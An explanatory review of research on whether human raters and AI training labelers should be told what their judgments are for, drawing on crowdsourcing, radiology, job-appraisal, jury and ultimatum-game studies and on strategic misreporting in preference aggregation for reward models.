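The experiment could have missed a larger effect. Some workers in the second group guessed the purpose anyway; one wrote that they had assumed the objects were cells. Workers who weren't told the purpose already found 90% of the cells by the coarse measure, which left little room for improvement. Chandler and Kapelner had also deliberately picked cells that were easy to recognize. Knowing the purpose is supposed to help most with cases the instructions did not foresee, and this task had almost none. The workers only had to click carefully, whereas someone comparing two answers about ginkgo has to decide what makes an answer good.

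### Pointless work or unchecked work

The message about discarding had a clearer effect on accuracy. With every image counted equally, the third group's fine accuracy was 7.2 points lower than that of workers who were told nothing. One might conclude that people work carelessly when they think the work is pointless, and that a rater who can't see any use for a label will be careless too.

However, the workers in the third group did not seem to find the work less meaningful than the second group did. Their average rating for meaning was 3.44, against 3.54 in the second group, and their ratings for purpose, enjoyment, accomplishment and recognition were not significantly lower either. Chandler and Kapelner's simpler explanation is that people who know nobody will check their clicks have no reason to place them carefully. Workers whose labels will be discarded need not worry about losing the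 fee or a good approval rating.

The pattern of errors fits this explanation. The average worker in the third group was only 3.7 points less accurate than the average worker in the second, about half the gap measured per image. This suggests that people who labeled many images account for much of the difference, as would be expected if some workers had realized they could click quickly and collect two cents each time. The workers' comments also fit, though they are only anecdotes. A worker in the cancer group apologized for a mouse that was too sensitive to click accurately, and nobody in the discard group wrote anything similar.

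The survey doesn't entirely rule out lost meaning as an explanation. It reached only people who had labeled an image and stayed to collect their pay, and those who most disliked pointless work may already have left. "Testing our system" is also a kind of purpose. But if Chandler and Kapelner are right, the useful thing to tell raters is that someone will look at their work, and a client can say that without revealing what the work is for.

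It also means some true information could make raters less careful. For example, an InstructGPT labeler who knew that OpenAI would discard ties would have had much the same reason as Chandler and Kapelner's third group to take less care in deciding which pairs were tied.

### How much selection could explain

Researchers can measure accuracy only for people who do some work, and telling people the purpose affects who does. If the cancer message led some less careful people to stay, they would have lowered their group's average accuracy, which could have hidden an improvement among the others.

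In this experiment the problem is probably small. Suppose the cancer message persuaded some people to stay and drove nobody away. Then about 5% of those who labeled images in that group (4.4 out of 80.6) would have left had they been in the second group. Even if they were 20 points less accurate than the rest, they would have lowered the group's average by only about one point.

Selection can't easily explain the discard group's result either. Chandler and Kapelner presume that the people who left would have done the worst work, in which case the true loss of accuracy was larger than the measured one. Even if everyone who left because of the warning would have labeled perfectly, their absence would have lowered the average worker's accuracy by about two points, less than the actual difference of 3.7 points.

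These calculations assume the message pushed everyone in the same direction. If it attracted some people and put off others, the groups could differ more than their sizes suggest.

### Other attempts to motivate people with a purpose

Chandler and Kapelner modeled their experiment partly on a laboratory study by Dan Ariely and colleagues, in which undergraduates built Lego models and searched sheets of letters. The results agreed where the two studies were comparable. Chandler and Kapelner said anyone could repeat their experiment by downloading and running the code, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

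The closest experiment on paid workers had a more encouraging result. *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* (Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues, 2011) varied both the pay for a Mechanical Turk task and whether the task was presented as helping others. Earlier researchers had found that higher pay attracted workers and sped them up but did not improve their work. Presenting the task as helping others did improve it. This framing also worked well together with pay, although some earlier research had suggested that money reduces people's goodwill.

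So the small effect on accuracy in the cancer experiment is not a general rule. But describing the work as charitable tells workers both what its purpose is and that the purpose is good, and a client with a less appealing purpose can't count on the same response. Many of the workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey already thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and hearing that from the client might not make anyone more careful.

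In *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, Lyons and Zhang (2019) tested two messages of roughly these kinds on unpaid volunteers from Zooniverse, a website where members of the public help scientists classify images. The task was to answer six questions about each of 1,061 photographs that herders had taken of the rangelands of northern Kenya, such as whether there were trees or animals in them. Zooniverse emailed 3,300 randomly chosen members, 1,100 for each of three versions of the project. The first version stressed the project's output, and its email told volunteers they would help advance crowd science and machine-learning algorithms. The second stressed the labor the project needed, and its email told volunteers they would save the researchers time and do work that student research assistants would otherwise be hired to do. The third had neither message.

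Only 197 people took part, in three groups of similar size (72, 64 and 61). Both messages reduced the number of images that each volunteer classified. Those who saw neither message classified more than twice as many as those who read about replacing research assistants, but their work was less accurate. They got all six answers right for 35% of the images, compared with 49% for volunteers who read about advancing science and 45% for those who read about replacing research assistants. Only the improvement among those who read about advancing science was statistically significant.

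This is nearly the reverse of what happened on Mechanical Turk, where telling people the purpose led them to do more work of about the same quality. Lyons and Zhang suggest that the messages attracted volunteers whose motives and skills better suited the task. Their survey of volunteers gives some evidence that different people took part, but fewer than half answered it. The messages could also have made the same kind of people work differently, and Lyons and Zhang say they can't separate the two explanations. Part of the improvement may be because people who classify fewer images get less tired or bored.

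All three versions of the project had the same scientific background, so every volunteer could find out what the research was about. The experiment therefore also doesn't show what happens when raters aren't told the purpose. The messages added one sentence to each page or email, which changed what the researchers emphasized. The rise from 35% to 49% is rather surprising for such a small change, and with about 65 people in each group, it would be unwise to expect an improvement of that size elsewhere.

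A test on library visitors found no benefit from appealing to a good cause instead of enjoyment. In *Investigating the Impact of ‘Emphasis Frames’ and Social Loafing on Player Motivation*, Kaufman, Flanagan and Punjasthitkul invited people to play a game in which they wrote tags for four images. Players who read "Help the library!" wrote an average of 10.0 tags, compared with 9.6 for those who read "Have fun!" (An invitation that mentioned a growing community of players got only 6.6, which is more relevant to effort in large groups.) The researchers counted the tags but did not check their quality, so the test measured effort and doesn't show whether either appeal made players more careful.

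### Telling people that they are training AI

There seems to be no published experiment since 2023 in which researchers gave the same chatbot answers to two groups of raters and told only one group what the ratings were for. The closest research uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

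For *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool had people accept or reject offers, some of them unfair, and told some participants that their responses would help to train an AI. According to TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the study, the 213 participants rejected unfair offers more often if they thought they were training an AI, even though each rejection cost them money. The same researchers ran five more experiments for *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) and again found that people changed their behavior to teach the AI what they wanted it to do. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, these experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants each, who played for between $1 and $6. The article also includes a warning to developers that people who know they are training AI will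 change their behavior intentionally.

An ultimatum game has no correct answer, so these experiments can't show whether people became more accurate. They do suggest that knowing the purpose can change what a judgment expresses. Someone who would personally like the ginkgo answer might still choose the cautious one after learning that the choice will train a chatbot for other patients. That choice is more useful to a developer who wants to know how a chatbot should behave, but less useful to one who wants to predict which answer users will like. Someone who checks only whether the labels changed would not know whether the data had become more or less useful for the developer's purpose.

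It is also unclear how well the result applies to professional raters. The participants made choices with their own small sums of money and presumably had no supervisor, quota or guidelines. A rater following a written rule about medical advice has less freedom to teach the model a personal idea of fairness.

### Radiologists with and without patients

Radiologists know what mammograms are for, so researchers can't hide the purpose from them. But researchers can study the effect of stakes by comparing how radiologists read when a patient depends on the result and when no patient does. If radiologists do better when a patient depends on them, that would be some reason to tell AI raters who will rely on their judgments.

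In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. The researchers compared the radiologists' laboratory decisions about whether to call women back for more tests with the original clinical decisions about the same mammograms. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there.

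The stakes may have made them more careful, but several other things had changed as well:

- In the clinic, the radiologists could use computer-aided diagnosis software, which the laboratory did not provide.
- The laboratory sets contained far more abnormal cases than radiologists normally see. Screening finds only about seven cancers per 1,000 women, and people may search differently when they expect more.
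- Radiologists in a study know that researchers are going to score them.
- Clinics often have targets for how many women radiologists should call back. A laboratory has no reason to enforce them.

In some comparisons, readers in the clinic also have a woman's earlier mammograms, but readers in the laboratory don't. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most previous studies found that these earlier images reduce false alarms.

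Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, tried to remove some of these differences. They gave 10 expert readers from the New South Wales screening program 200 examinations each, all of which the same reader had reported on in the previous five years. Five read their set once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory, with the patients' earlier mammograms both times. The other five read theirs in a laboratory without the earlier mammograms. None of these rereadings affected a patient.

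The reading at the usual workplace is the most useful for judging the effect of stakes, because the readers had familiar surroundings and similar information. Soh and colleagues found that its agreement with the original reports was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the laboratory, agreement was 0.73, or 0.69 without the earlier mammograms. When five other experts read one set twice under identical laboratory conditions, the agreement between their first and second readings was 0.77. Reading with no patient at stake therefore changed the readers' decisions only slightly more than repeating a reading did.

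Readers also tended to score higher in the test than they had in the clinic, the opposite of what Gur and colleagues found. This part of the reply is weaker than it looks, because the test sets were chosen to include many cancers that the reader had originally missed. Soh and colleagues aimed for 10 missed and 10 caught in each set, but could find enough missed cancers for only five of the 10 readers. Someone who usually catches most cancers would be expected to improve on a second attempt at such a set, even if the setting and the stakes made no difference.

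A later study, *Radiologist Self-training*, compared radiologists' performance in two settings, with no patient depending on the readings in either. It covers 562 readings of practice sets by 335 Australian radiologists, some at workshops and others at their own clinics, and reports no significant overall difference. The radiologists were not randomly assigned to a setting, but the result suggests that being in a clinic is not enough by itself to improve performance.

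The case that real stakes make radiologists more accurate is therefore fairly weak. Even if it were stronger, it would not apply directly to raters. A radiologist sees one woman's images and makes a decision about her, while a rater who hears that "patients will rely on this" still doesn't know which patients, or how much one comparison will matter to them.

### What annotators think would help

People who build self-driving cars also complain that annotators don't know enough about the purpose. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe between October 2024 and April 2025. They sorted the problems the experts described into 18 types, including "lack of purpose knowledge". They concluded that annotators who don't know what a dataset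 is for judge inconsistently which objects are relevant and where their boundaries lie.

A machine-learning expert said annotators often say they could do the work better if they knew what it "was supposed to train for". A university researcher said requirements pass through several organizations before they reach annotators, and the purpose stops being passed on along the way.

Interviews like these are good for showing how ignorance could cause an error. For example, one expert warned annotators not to draw the box around an object too small, because underestimating its size causes trouble for collision avoidance. An annotator who knows that the boxes will help a car avoid collisions has a reason to include a doubtful edge. Otherwise, the annotator may think a tighter box is more careful work. Chandler and Kapelner's experiment could not have found this kind of benefit, because its workers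 never had to make such a choice.

But the interviews can't show how many errors come from not knowing the purpose. Saeeda and colleagues counted how often interviewees mentioned each problem. Among the consistency problems, ambiguous instructions came up most, and not knowing the purpose was one of the less common. The interviewees were also mainly engineers, researchers and quality specialists, so the remark about knowing what the data would train is an engineer's account of what annotators say.

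Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, surveyed professional annotators at five companies and kept 298 answers after removing unreliable ones. The annotators, too, named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of trouble concentrating (50%) and poor images (45%). They expected both longer descriptions and pictures to help.

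Rädsch and colleagues then tested this on 156 professionals and 708 Mechanical Turk workers, who outlined surgical instruments in 14,040 images. Some got a short text, some a longer one with more detail and counterexamples, and some the longer text with pictures. The longer text alone made no significant difference. Adding pictures to it cut the odds of a severe error, meaning an outline that missed the instrument completely, to 0.37 times the odds with the short text. Most of the improvement was on difficult images.

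The annotators had been right about pictures and wrong about text, even though they did this work every day, so what annotators ask for should be tested before anyone assumes it will help. Saeeda and colleagues' interviews don't test whether knowing the purpose helps. When the purpose matters because it settles a practical choice, a client could also show annotators the right choice. A picture of a correctly drawn box around a half-hidden cyclist might help as much as an explanation of collision avoidance, and it would still work if the annotator didn't know that the client made cars.

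## Does knowing the consequences distort ratings?

Managers rate their staff more generously when pay or promotion depends on the result than when only a researcher will see it. This is the best-documented effect of telling raters what a judgment is for, but the evidence comes from job appraisals, where a manager who learns that a rating will decide a pay rise also knows who will gain or lose by it. Whether people who rate AI systems would react the same way depends on why managers are generous.

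### Appraisals that affect pay

*Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) pooled 22 studies that compared ratings made for administrative purposes, such as pay, promotion or retention, with ratings made for research or to help employees improve. Earlier research was split, with about half finding that administrative ratings were more lenient.

On average, administrative ratings were 0.25 standard deviations higher than ratings collected for research. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings are spread around their average. If managers' ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, an employee who gets 3.5 in a research project would get about 3.7 in a pay review.

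Jawahar and Williams's main figure is 0.32, or about a third of a standard deviation. They assumed that 40% of the variation in appraisal ratings is measurement error, which widens the spread of ratings and makes a difference between groups look smaller by comparison. To correct for this, they divided the original figure of 0.25 by the square root of 0.6. The uncorrected 0.25 is more relevant to someone who has to work with the raw ratings.

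Three studies from 1951, 1953 and 1973 supply 92% of the total sample of 57,775, so the result is less solid than the sample size suggests. To keep those three from dominating the average, Jawahar and Williams counted each study equally, which gives an average effect of 0.25. Weighting the studies by size gives 0.40. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 0.25 average, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.38. But the studies differed so much that the true effect in a particular setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.46 to 1.11, so managers in some workplaces may be harsher when pay is at stake.

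Some of this variation follows a pattern. The table shows how much higher administrative ratings were in different kinds of study, in standard deviations, corrected for measurement error.

| What differed between the studies | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Real workplaces: 0.41 | Laboratories: 0.09 |
| Raters | People working in organizations: 0.50 | Students: 0.22 |
| Direction | Superiors rating subordinates: 0.40 | Subordinates rating superiors: 0.09 |
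| What raters saw | People they observed directly: 0.41 | Written descriptions: 0.15; videotapes: −0.04 |

Several of these figures come from very few studies, such as six in laboratories and two with videotapes. Still, they fit the reasons Jawahar and Williams give for leniency. Managers may want to avoid giving bad news, get a raise for a subordinate they like, or encourage a poor performer. Some also mark down good workers who are rebellious. Nearly all these motives depend on a continuing relationship between manager and employee.

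A rater who compares two chatbot answers about ginkgo doesn't have a working relationship with the chatbot to protect. The nearest equivalents in the table are probably the laboratory studies and the written descriptions, where the effect was small. So the appraisal research is a weak reason to expect much leniency from ordinary raters who know the purpose. The concern applies more to people who rate a colleague's work or whose employer will suffer from a bad result.

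The form of the question may also matter. The effect was 0.34 on ordinary rating scales but 0.18 on forced-choice scales, which psychologists introduced into appraisals to stop managers from inflating their ratings. Only three studies used forced-choice scales, so the difference could easily be chance. Comparing two chatbot answers similarly limits leniency, since a generous rater can't prefer both. Leniency is therefore a bigger problem when raters score each answer or decide whether it passes.

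### Are generous ratings less accurate?

Jawahar and Williams measured how high the ratings were, which isn't the same as how accurate they were. If every manager added 0.2 points to every rating, a company could still tell its best employees from its worst.

One way to check for a loss of accuracy is to measure how well two supervisors agree about the same employees. Across 224 samples of supervisors' ratings, the best estimate of the correlation between two supervisors' overall ratings is 0.61 when the ratings are for research and 0.45 when they are for administrative purposes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. On the usual interpretation, about 61% of the variation in a supervisor's research ratings, but only 45% in administrative ratings, reflects something another supervisor would also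 notice, and the rest is error or one supervisor's peculiar view.

The loss of reliability is substantial enough that, by the standard formula for averaging raters, a company would need two supervisors' ratings for pay decisions (combined reliability 0.62) to match one supervisor's ratings for research.

However, the two figures come from different samples of workers, and the workplaces may have differed in other ways. Leniency could also explain part of the gap. If almost everyone gets a 4 or a 5, the ratings squeeze real differences between employees into a narrow range, and small disagreements count for more. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two supervisors who share a prejudice will agree with each other.

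A stronger test is whether ratings match something measured separately. Jawahar and Williams cite an analysis in which job interview results correlated at 0.47 with research ratings but only 0.36 with administrative ones, as one would expect if stakes made ratings less accurate. But another analysis found the opposite for mental ability tests, with correlations of 0.57 for research ratings and 0.83 for administrative ones, though the 0.83 came from only 10 small studies with 581 people in total. So there is fairly good evidence that stakes make managers more lenient, but the evidence on whether they make managers less accurate is mixed.

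Jawahar and Williams call telling managers that their ratings are for research and then using them to set pay "a one-time solution at best" and dishonest at worst. A developer that told raters their scores were only for research and then used them to decide on a release would have the same problem once the raters found out. Jawahar and Williams instead suggest making raters more comfortable giving honest criticism, for instance through more frequent feedback, or holding them accountable for their ratings, though they note that there was little research on how to do either reliably with real managers.

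### Why courts keep the sentence from jurors

Jurors know what a verdict is for, but American courts usually don't tell them what punishment will follow. The Fifth Circuit (1993), a federal appeals court, called it a well-established principle that "a jury has no concern with the consequences of its verdict." The argument is that the jury determines guilt and the judge determines the sentence. The appeals court in *United States v. Carlton Mayo* gave this reason for upholding a refusal to tell jurors the range of possible punishments, which the defendant had wanted them to know. This argument doesn't apply where jurors have a role in sentencing, as in death penalty cases.

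The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shannon v. United States* (1994). Shannon raised an insanity defense to a federal charge and asked the judge to tell jurors that a verdict of "not guilty only by reason of insanity" would lead to involuntary commitment. The judge refused, the jury found Shannon guilty, and he received a sentence of 15 years without parole. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

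Shannon's worry was reasonable. Jurors who don't know about commitment may suppose that the defendant will walk out of court, and some might convict a person they believe to be insane in order to prevent that. People who aren't told the consequences can still guess at them, and their guesses may be worse than the truth. The Supreme Court made some allowance for this, saying that a judge might need to correct the record if a witness or prosecutor told the jury that the defendant would "go free".

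Raters also guess at downstream uses they aren't told about. Someone who labels medical answers without knowing the product may assume that a doctor will check them, and so approve advice that no patient should get. If raters are likely to make the same wrong guess, the client could correct it without telling them everything else about the product.

Experiments with mock jurors have had mixed results on whether harsher penalties change verdicts. In 1978 the psychologist Norbert Kerr found that mock jurors convicted less often when the prescribed penalty was more severe, apparently because they demanded stronger proof. In 1994 Jonathan Freedman and colleagues found little sign of this effect. Even if Kerr was right, the jurors weren't necessarily being irrational. Convicting an innocent person is worse when the penalty is harsher, so it makes some sense to want stronger proof.

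Courts can withhold the penalty from jurors partly because they give them a standard of proof to use instead. In a criminal trial, jurors must be convinced beyond a reasonable doubt, however long the sentence. The standard is vague, but it makes clear that a mere probability of guilt isn't enough. A labeler told only to "flag harmful medical advice" has no such standard, so a client who withheld the consequences as courts do would also need to supply one.

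### People who think they are training an AI

The closest evidence on AI training comes from Treiman, Ho and Kool's experiments with the ultimatum game, which varied what people knew about the purpose. In this game, rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would therefore accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

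In the first of their 2023 experiments, Treiman and colleagues gave each participant 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. The other 103 heard nothing about training. Each participant received a bonus of 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents.

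People who thought they were training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3), but the two groups accepted fair offers equally often. Based on a rough calculation from the published test statistics, the difference in acceptance rates for unfair offers was a little over a third of a standard deviation, about the same size as the effect of purpose on job appraisals.

That could be self-interest, since an AI that had learned to be fair would make its trainers better offers in the later session, where the bonus was three times as large. In the second experiment, Treiman and colleagues therefore told 107 participants that only other people would meet the AI. This group turned down unfair offers about as often as the 127 who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups did so roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations more often than the 101 who heard nothing about training. Both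 groups also accepted somewhat fewer fair offers, probably because they turned down more offers of $4.

Generosity toward future players may not fully explain this behavior. According to TRIADS, the results were remarkably similar when participants heard that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI. In experiments that Treiman and colleagues published in 2024, people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers when they played again, even though the researchers had told them that their responses would no longer train anything. This suggests that they weren't giving up money only to teach the AI.

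Kool told WashU that participants might not have been thinking about future consequences at all, and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this idea by reversing the AI's role. The AI would learn to respond to offers, and in a later session the participants or other people would make offers to it. A calculating participant who expected to make those offers would accept unfair ones now, both to get the money and to teach the AI to accept unfair offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests they relied more on intuition than on calculation.

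Another possible explanation is that people felt watched. In the 2023 experiments, participants who were training an AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with a reminder that their choice would train the AI. The other participants saw no webcam. People may act on their principles more when they think someone is looking. An experiment that showed everyone the same webcam and varied only what participants believed about training could help separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of believing that their choices train an AI.

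For a developer, it matters which explanation is right. If raters are deliberately teaching the model, a fuller account of the product should help them teach it the right things. Treiman and colleagues never told participants how the AI would learn from their choices, and they expect people would adapt if they knew. If the change is mostly intuition or habit, a fuller account may help less. Raters may also carry the habit from a training project to a later one meant to measure what users naturally prefer.

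### When is a change a bias?

Treiman and colleagues describe the change as a problem for algorithms that try to learn unbiased representations of human preferences. That's true for some uses but not all.

It is a problem for a company that wants to predict which offers customers will accept. But a company building an AI that will make offers may want to know which offers people think an AI ought to make. Rejections that cost people money are decent evidence of that, and may be better evidence than the choices of people who didn't know about the training and perhaps took a bad offer because 10 cents is better than nothing.

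Similarly, a chatbot developer who mixes labelers' personal preferences with their views on how a chatbot should treat everyone won't know what the reward model has learned. The simplest remedy is to ask labelers specifically for one or the other, with a question such as "Which answer would you prefer?" or "Which answer should the chatbot give to people in this situation?"

This defense has limits. If a rater marks a true statement about ginkgo as false because patients might misuse it, the label is wrong whatever the developer wanted. People also disagree about how an AI should behave. In 2016, Twitter users expressed a view of sorts on this when they deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations, to produce racist and antisemitic posts. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

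### What the stakes should change

A yes-or-no label should sometimes change when the rater learns the stakes, even if the rater's estimate of the probability that "yes" is correct stays the same. The rater should answer "yes" when that probability is above 50% if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, but above 10% if a miss is nine times as bad.

This can change a dataset substantially. A rater might review 100 medical answers and put the chance of a violation at 5% for 60 of them, 30% for 30, and 80% for 10. If those probabilities are right, about 20 of the answers break the rules. The table shows the results at each threshold.

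| | Flag above 50% | Flag above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 10 | 40 |
| Violations caught | 8 | 17 |
| False alarms | 2 | 23 |
| Violations missed | 12 | 3 |
| Total cost if both errors cost 1 | 14 | 26 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1 | 110 | 50 |

The rater believes the same things in both columns. The lower threshold is right for a product where misses do great harm, and the higher one is right where misses and false alarms are equally bad. But someone who saw only the labels might think the chatbot had become four times as dangerous, or that hearing about patients had made the rater overreact.

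Other shifts are harder to justify. In clinical trials, assessors who knew which patients had received the new treatment were more lenient toward everyone, but most lenient toward the treated patients. A different threshold might explain the general leniency, but not the difference between the groups. A rater who is only being more cautious should be equally cautious about every model's answers. High stakes can't justify a rater who learns the client's name and becomes stricter only about models from the client's competitors.

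Asking raters for probabilities avoids most of this trouble. The developer can set a threshold of 50% for an app that suggests party games and 10% for one that answers patients' questions, and can change either later without paying to relabel the data. Raters therefore need to know the stakes, or a threshold that someone else has worked out from them, only when they are asked for a verdict rather than a probability.

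People aren't always good at estimating probabilities. A threshold of 10% works only if raters can distinguish a 5% risk from a 15% one, and many probably can't. The developer can check their estimates by having experts examine the answers rated "30%" and count how many break the rules. Raters who know the stakes may also exaggerate. Someone who fears for patients and thinks the real figure is 30% might write 60% to make sure the developer acts. Withholding the stakes is therefore more attractive when raters give probabilities, because they lose little by not knowing the stakes and have one less reason to inflate their answers.

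### Ratings meant to move the average

Exaggeration works best for a rater who knows the aggregation rule. Suppose five people score a chatbot's answer from 1 to 10, and the developer uses the mean. Four give 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the fifth believes the answer deserves a 6. An honest 6 produces a mean of 4.4, but a 10 produces 5.2, which is closer to 6. A rater who cares about the outcome therefore has a reason to exaggerate.

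If the developer uses the median, the middle score when all five are put in order, the result is 4 whether the fifth rater reports 6 or 10. Lying could even backfire if the other scores were 3, 4, 5 and 5. An honest 6 would then give a median of 5, and the fifth rater could change that only by reporting a score below 5, which would move the result further from 6. More generally, a rater who wants the median to be as close as possible to their own opinion can never do better than to report that opinion honestly.

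When all the raters exaggerate, the mean can stay close to their honest average while the individual scores become useless. Suppose all five raters know that their scores will be averaged, know roughly what the others think, and want the mean to match their own opinion. The two who believe 5 and 6 will report 10, and the three who believe 3, 4 and 4 will report 1. The mean is then 4.6, close to the honest 4.4, but a researcher who looked at the individual scores would conclude that the raters were sharply divided over an answer they all considered mediocre.

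The median also has a drawback, because with the original four scores, nothing the fifth rater reports can change the result. If that rater is the only one who has nursed patients with tardive dyskinesia, the developer has discarded the most valuable opinion on the panel. The median limits the influence of experts as well as liars, unless the developer can identify the experts some other way.

### Strategic answers in preference training

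Most preference training asks labelers to choose between two answers, so they can't exaggerate by giving an extreme score, but they can by choosing one kind of answer more often than they really prefer it. Under the logistic formula that reward models use, if a labeler prefers cautious answers 60% of the time, the implied value of caution is about 0.4 points of reward. If the same labeler decides to choose the cautious answer 95% of the time, the implied value is about 2.9 points.

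*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of AI systems that combine many people's preferences, describes annotators as "strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule". The usual way of training a reward model on pooled comparisons resembles the Borda count, an election method in which a candidate earns a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Voters can abuse a Borda count by ranking their favorite's strongest rival last. Similarly, a labeler who likes answer A best could rate a nonsensical answer C above B to help A beat B, its only serious competitor.

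Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out how much harm labelers could do by misreporting their preferences. They call a training method strategyproof if no labeler can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do. They proved that two existing methods designed for labelers with diverse preferences are not strategyproof.

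One of their examples can be adapted to a chatbot. Suppose one labeler cares only about accuracy and another only about friendliness. The chatbot can answer in a balanced style, which scores 0.5 on each quality, or in a blunt style, which scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. If both labelers are honest, a method that maximizes their total satisfaction chooses the balanced style, because its total is 1 and the blunt style's is 0.75.

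Now suppose the labeler who cares about accuracy pretends to dislike friendliness as strongly as the other labeler likes it. Their views on friendliness cancel out, so only accuracy counts and the method chooses the blunt style. The dishonest labeler's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the honest labeler's falls from 0.5 to 0.

In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can make the final model almost arbitrarily bad under one of these methods. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* labelers, no fully strategyproof method, meaning one that gives labelers no incentive to misreport their preferences, can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the satisfaction that the best possible model would provide. For a team of 40 labelers, like the one used to train InstructGPT, this limit is 2.5%.

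The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either let one fixed voter decide everything or choose between only two fixed options. If one labeler decides everything, the result may be terrible for the other 39, and if the method can choose between only two kinds of behavior, everyone may dislike both. These are worst cases, and a team whose members mostly agree would lose much less.

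Their proposed compromise again uses the median. The developer estimates each labeler's preferences separately, takes the median weight for each quality, and then chooses the behavior that does best under the least favorable preferences consistent with the data. A labeler can still gain a little by lying, because the estimates are uncertain, but the limit on that gain roughly halves when each labeler makes four times as many comparisons. With enough labelers and comparisons from each, the model also approaches the best possible one.

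The guarantee requires fairly strong assumptions. Each labeler's satisfaction must be a weighted sum of measurable qualities, and the developer must be able to adjust each quality independently. Chatbots may not allow this, since an answer with more warnings is usually also longer and less direct. The developer would also need enough comparisons from each labeler to estimate that person's preferences separately, whereas OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on all labelers' comparisons together.

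Other researchers try to reward honest ratings. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for a way to weight workers' feedback so that truthful workers gain more influence or pay over time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes for questions whose answers nobody can check. In one of them, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict what others will say, and they are rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

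This theory shows what a strategic labeler could do, but there seems to be no published estimate of how often paid labelers actually misreport their preferences to steer a model. Most have little to gain from it. They may never use the finished chatbot, they usually don't know what the other labelers think, and exaggeration could cost them pay if a client checks their work against the majority. Misreporting is more likely to come from people with strong political or commercial interests in a model's answers, and from users whose feedback goes straight into training.

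Hiding the aggregation rule gives limited protection against such people. Someone who wants the chatbot to be more cautious can guess, without knowing the formula, that choosing the cautious answer every time will help. But if the rule rewards exaggeration, manipulators can learn from the published details how far to exaggerate and which rivals to mark down. A developer that uses a median has less reason to hide the rule, because a rater who understands it will see little point in lying.

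## Can a label be valid if the rater does not know what question it will answer?

A careful and honest rater can produce the wrong label if the developer later uses it to answer a question that nobody asked the rater. A label is valid for a use when it measures what that use requires, so the same label can be valid for one product and misleading for another. The experiments here mostly vary the question raters are asked, though a few also vary what raters know about the purpose or consequences of their labels.

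Suppose a developer wants to know whether the ginkgo answer breaks a rule against harmful medical advice. The developer could split the rule into factual questions: whether the answer recommends a supplement, whether it gives a dose, and whether it leaves out the doctor who prescribed the drug. Raters could answer these without seeing the rule, and a computer could work out the verdict. But researchers who compared this method with asking raters directly whether an answer breaks a rule found that the two gave different results.

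### Marking features and judging violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up four rules in *Judging facts, judging norms*. An item broke a rule if it had any one of three features.

| Rule | Features that broke it |
|---|---|
| Dress code for an office or school | Shows a lot of skin; has text, graphics or images; includes short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High in sugar; contains a lot of fried food; has less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
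| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; poorly groomed; looks aggressive |
| Comments on an online forum | Negative about race, religion or another sensitive characteristic; threatening; obscene |

The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule and recruited 3,373 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada. One group never saw the rule and only marked which of the three features were present. These marks are descriptive labels, which record whether a factual feature is present. The researchers counted a violation if a worker had marked at least one feature. A second group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified the decision. Their verdicts are normative labels, which record whether someone has broken a rule. Twenty people judged every item in each condition, for a total of 40,000 judgments per condition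 for each rule.

The descriptive labels implied more violations under all four rules. For each item, Balagopalan and colleagues compared the percentage of workers in each group whose answers implied a violation. The average absolute gap was about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. Chance inflates those figures, because even two groups of 20 people answering the same question would differ by about 13 points on an item that divides opinion evenly. The average signed difference is a better guide because chance differences mostly cancel out. It was less than 8 points for clothes and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs.

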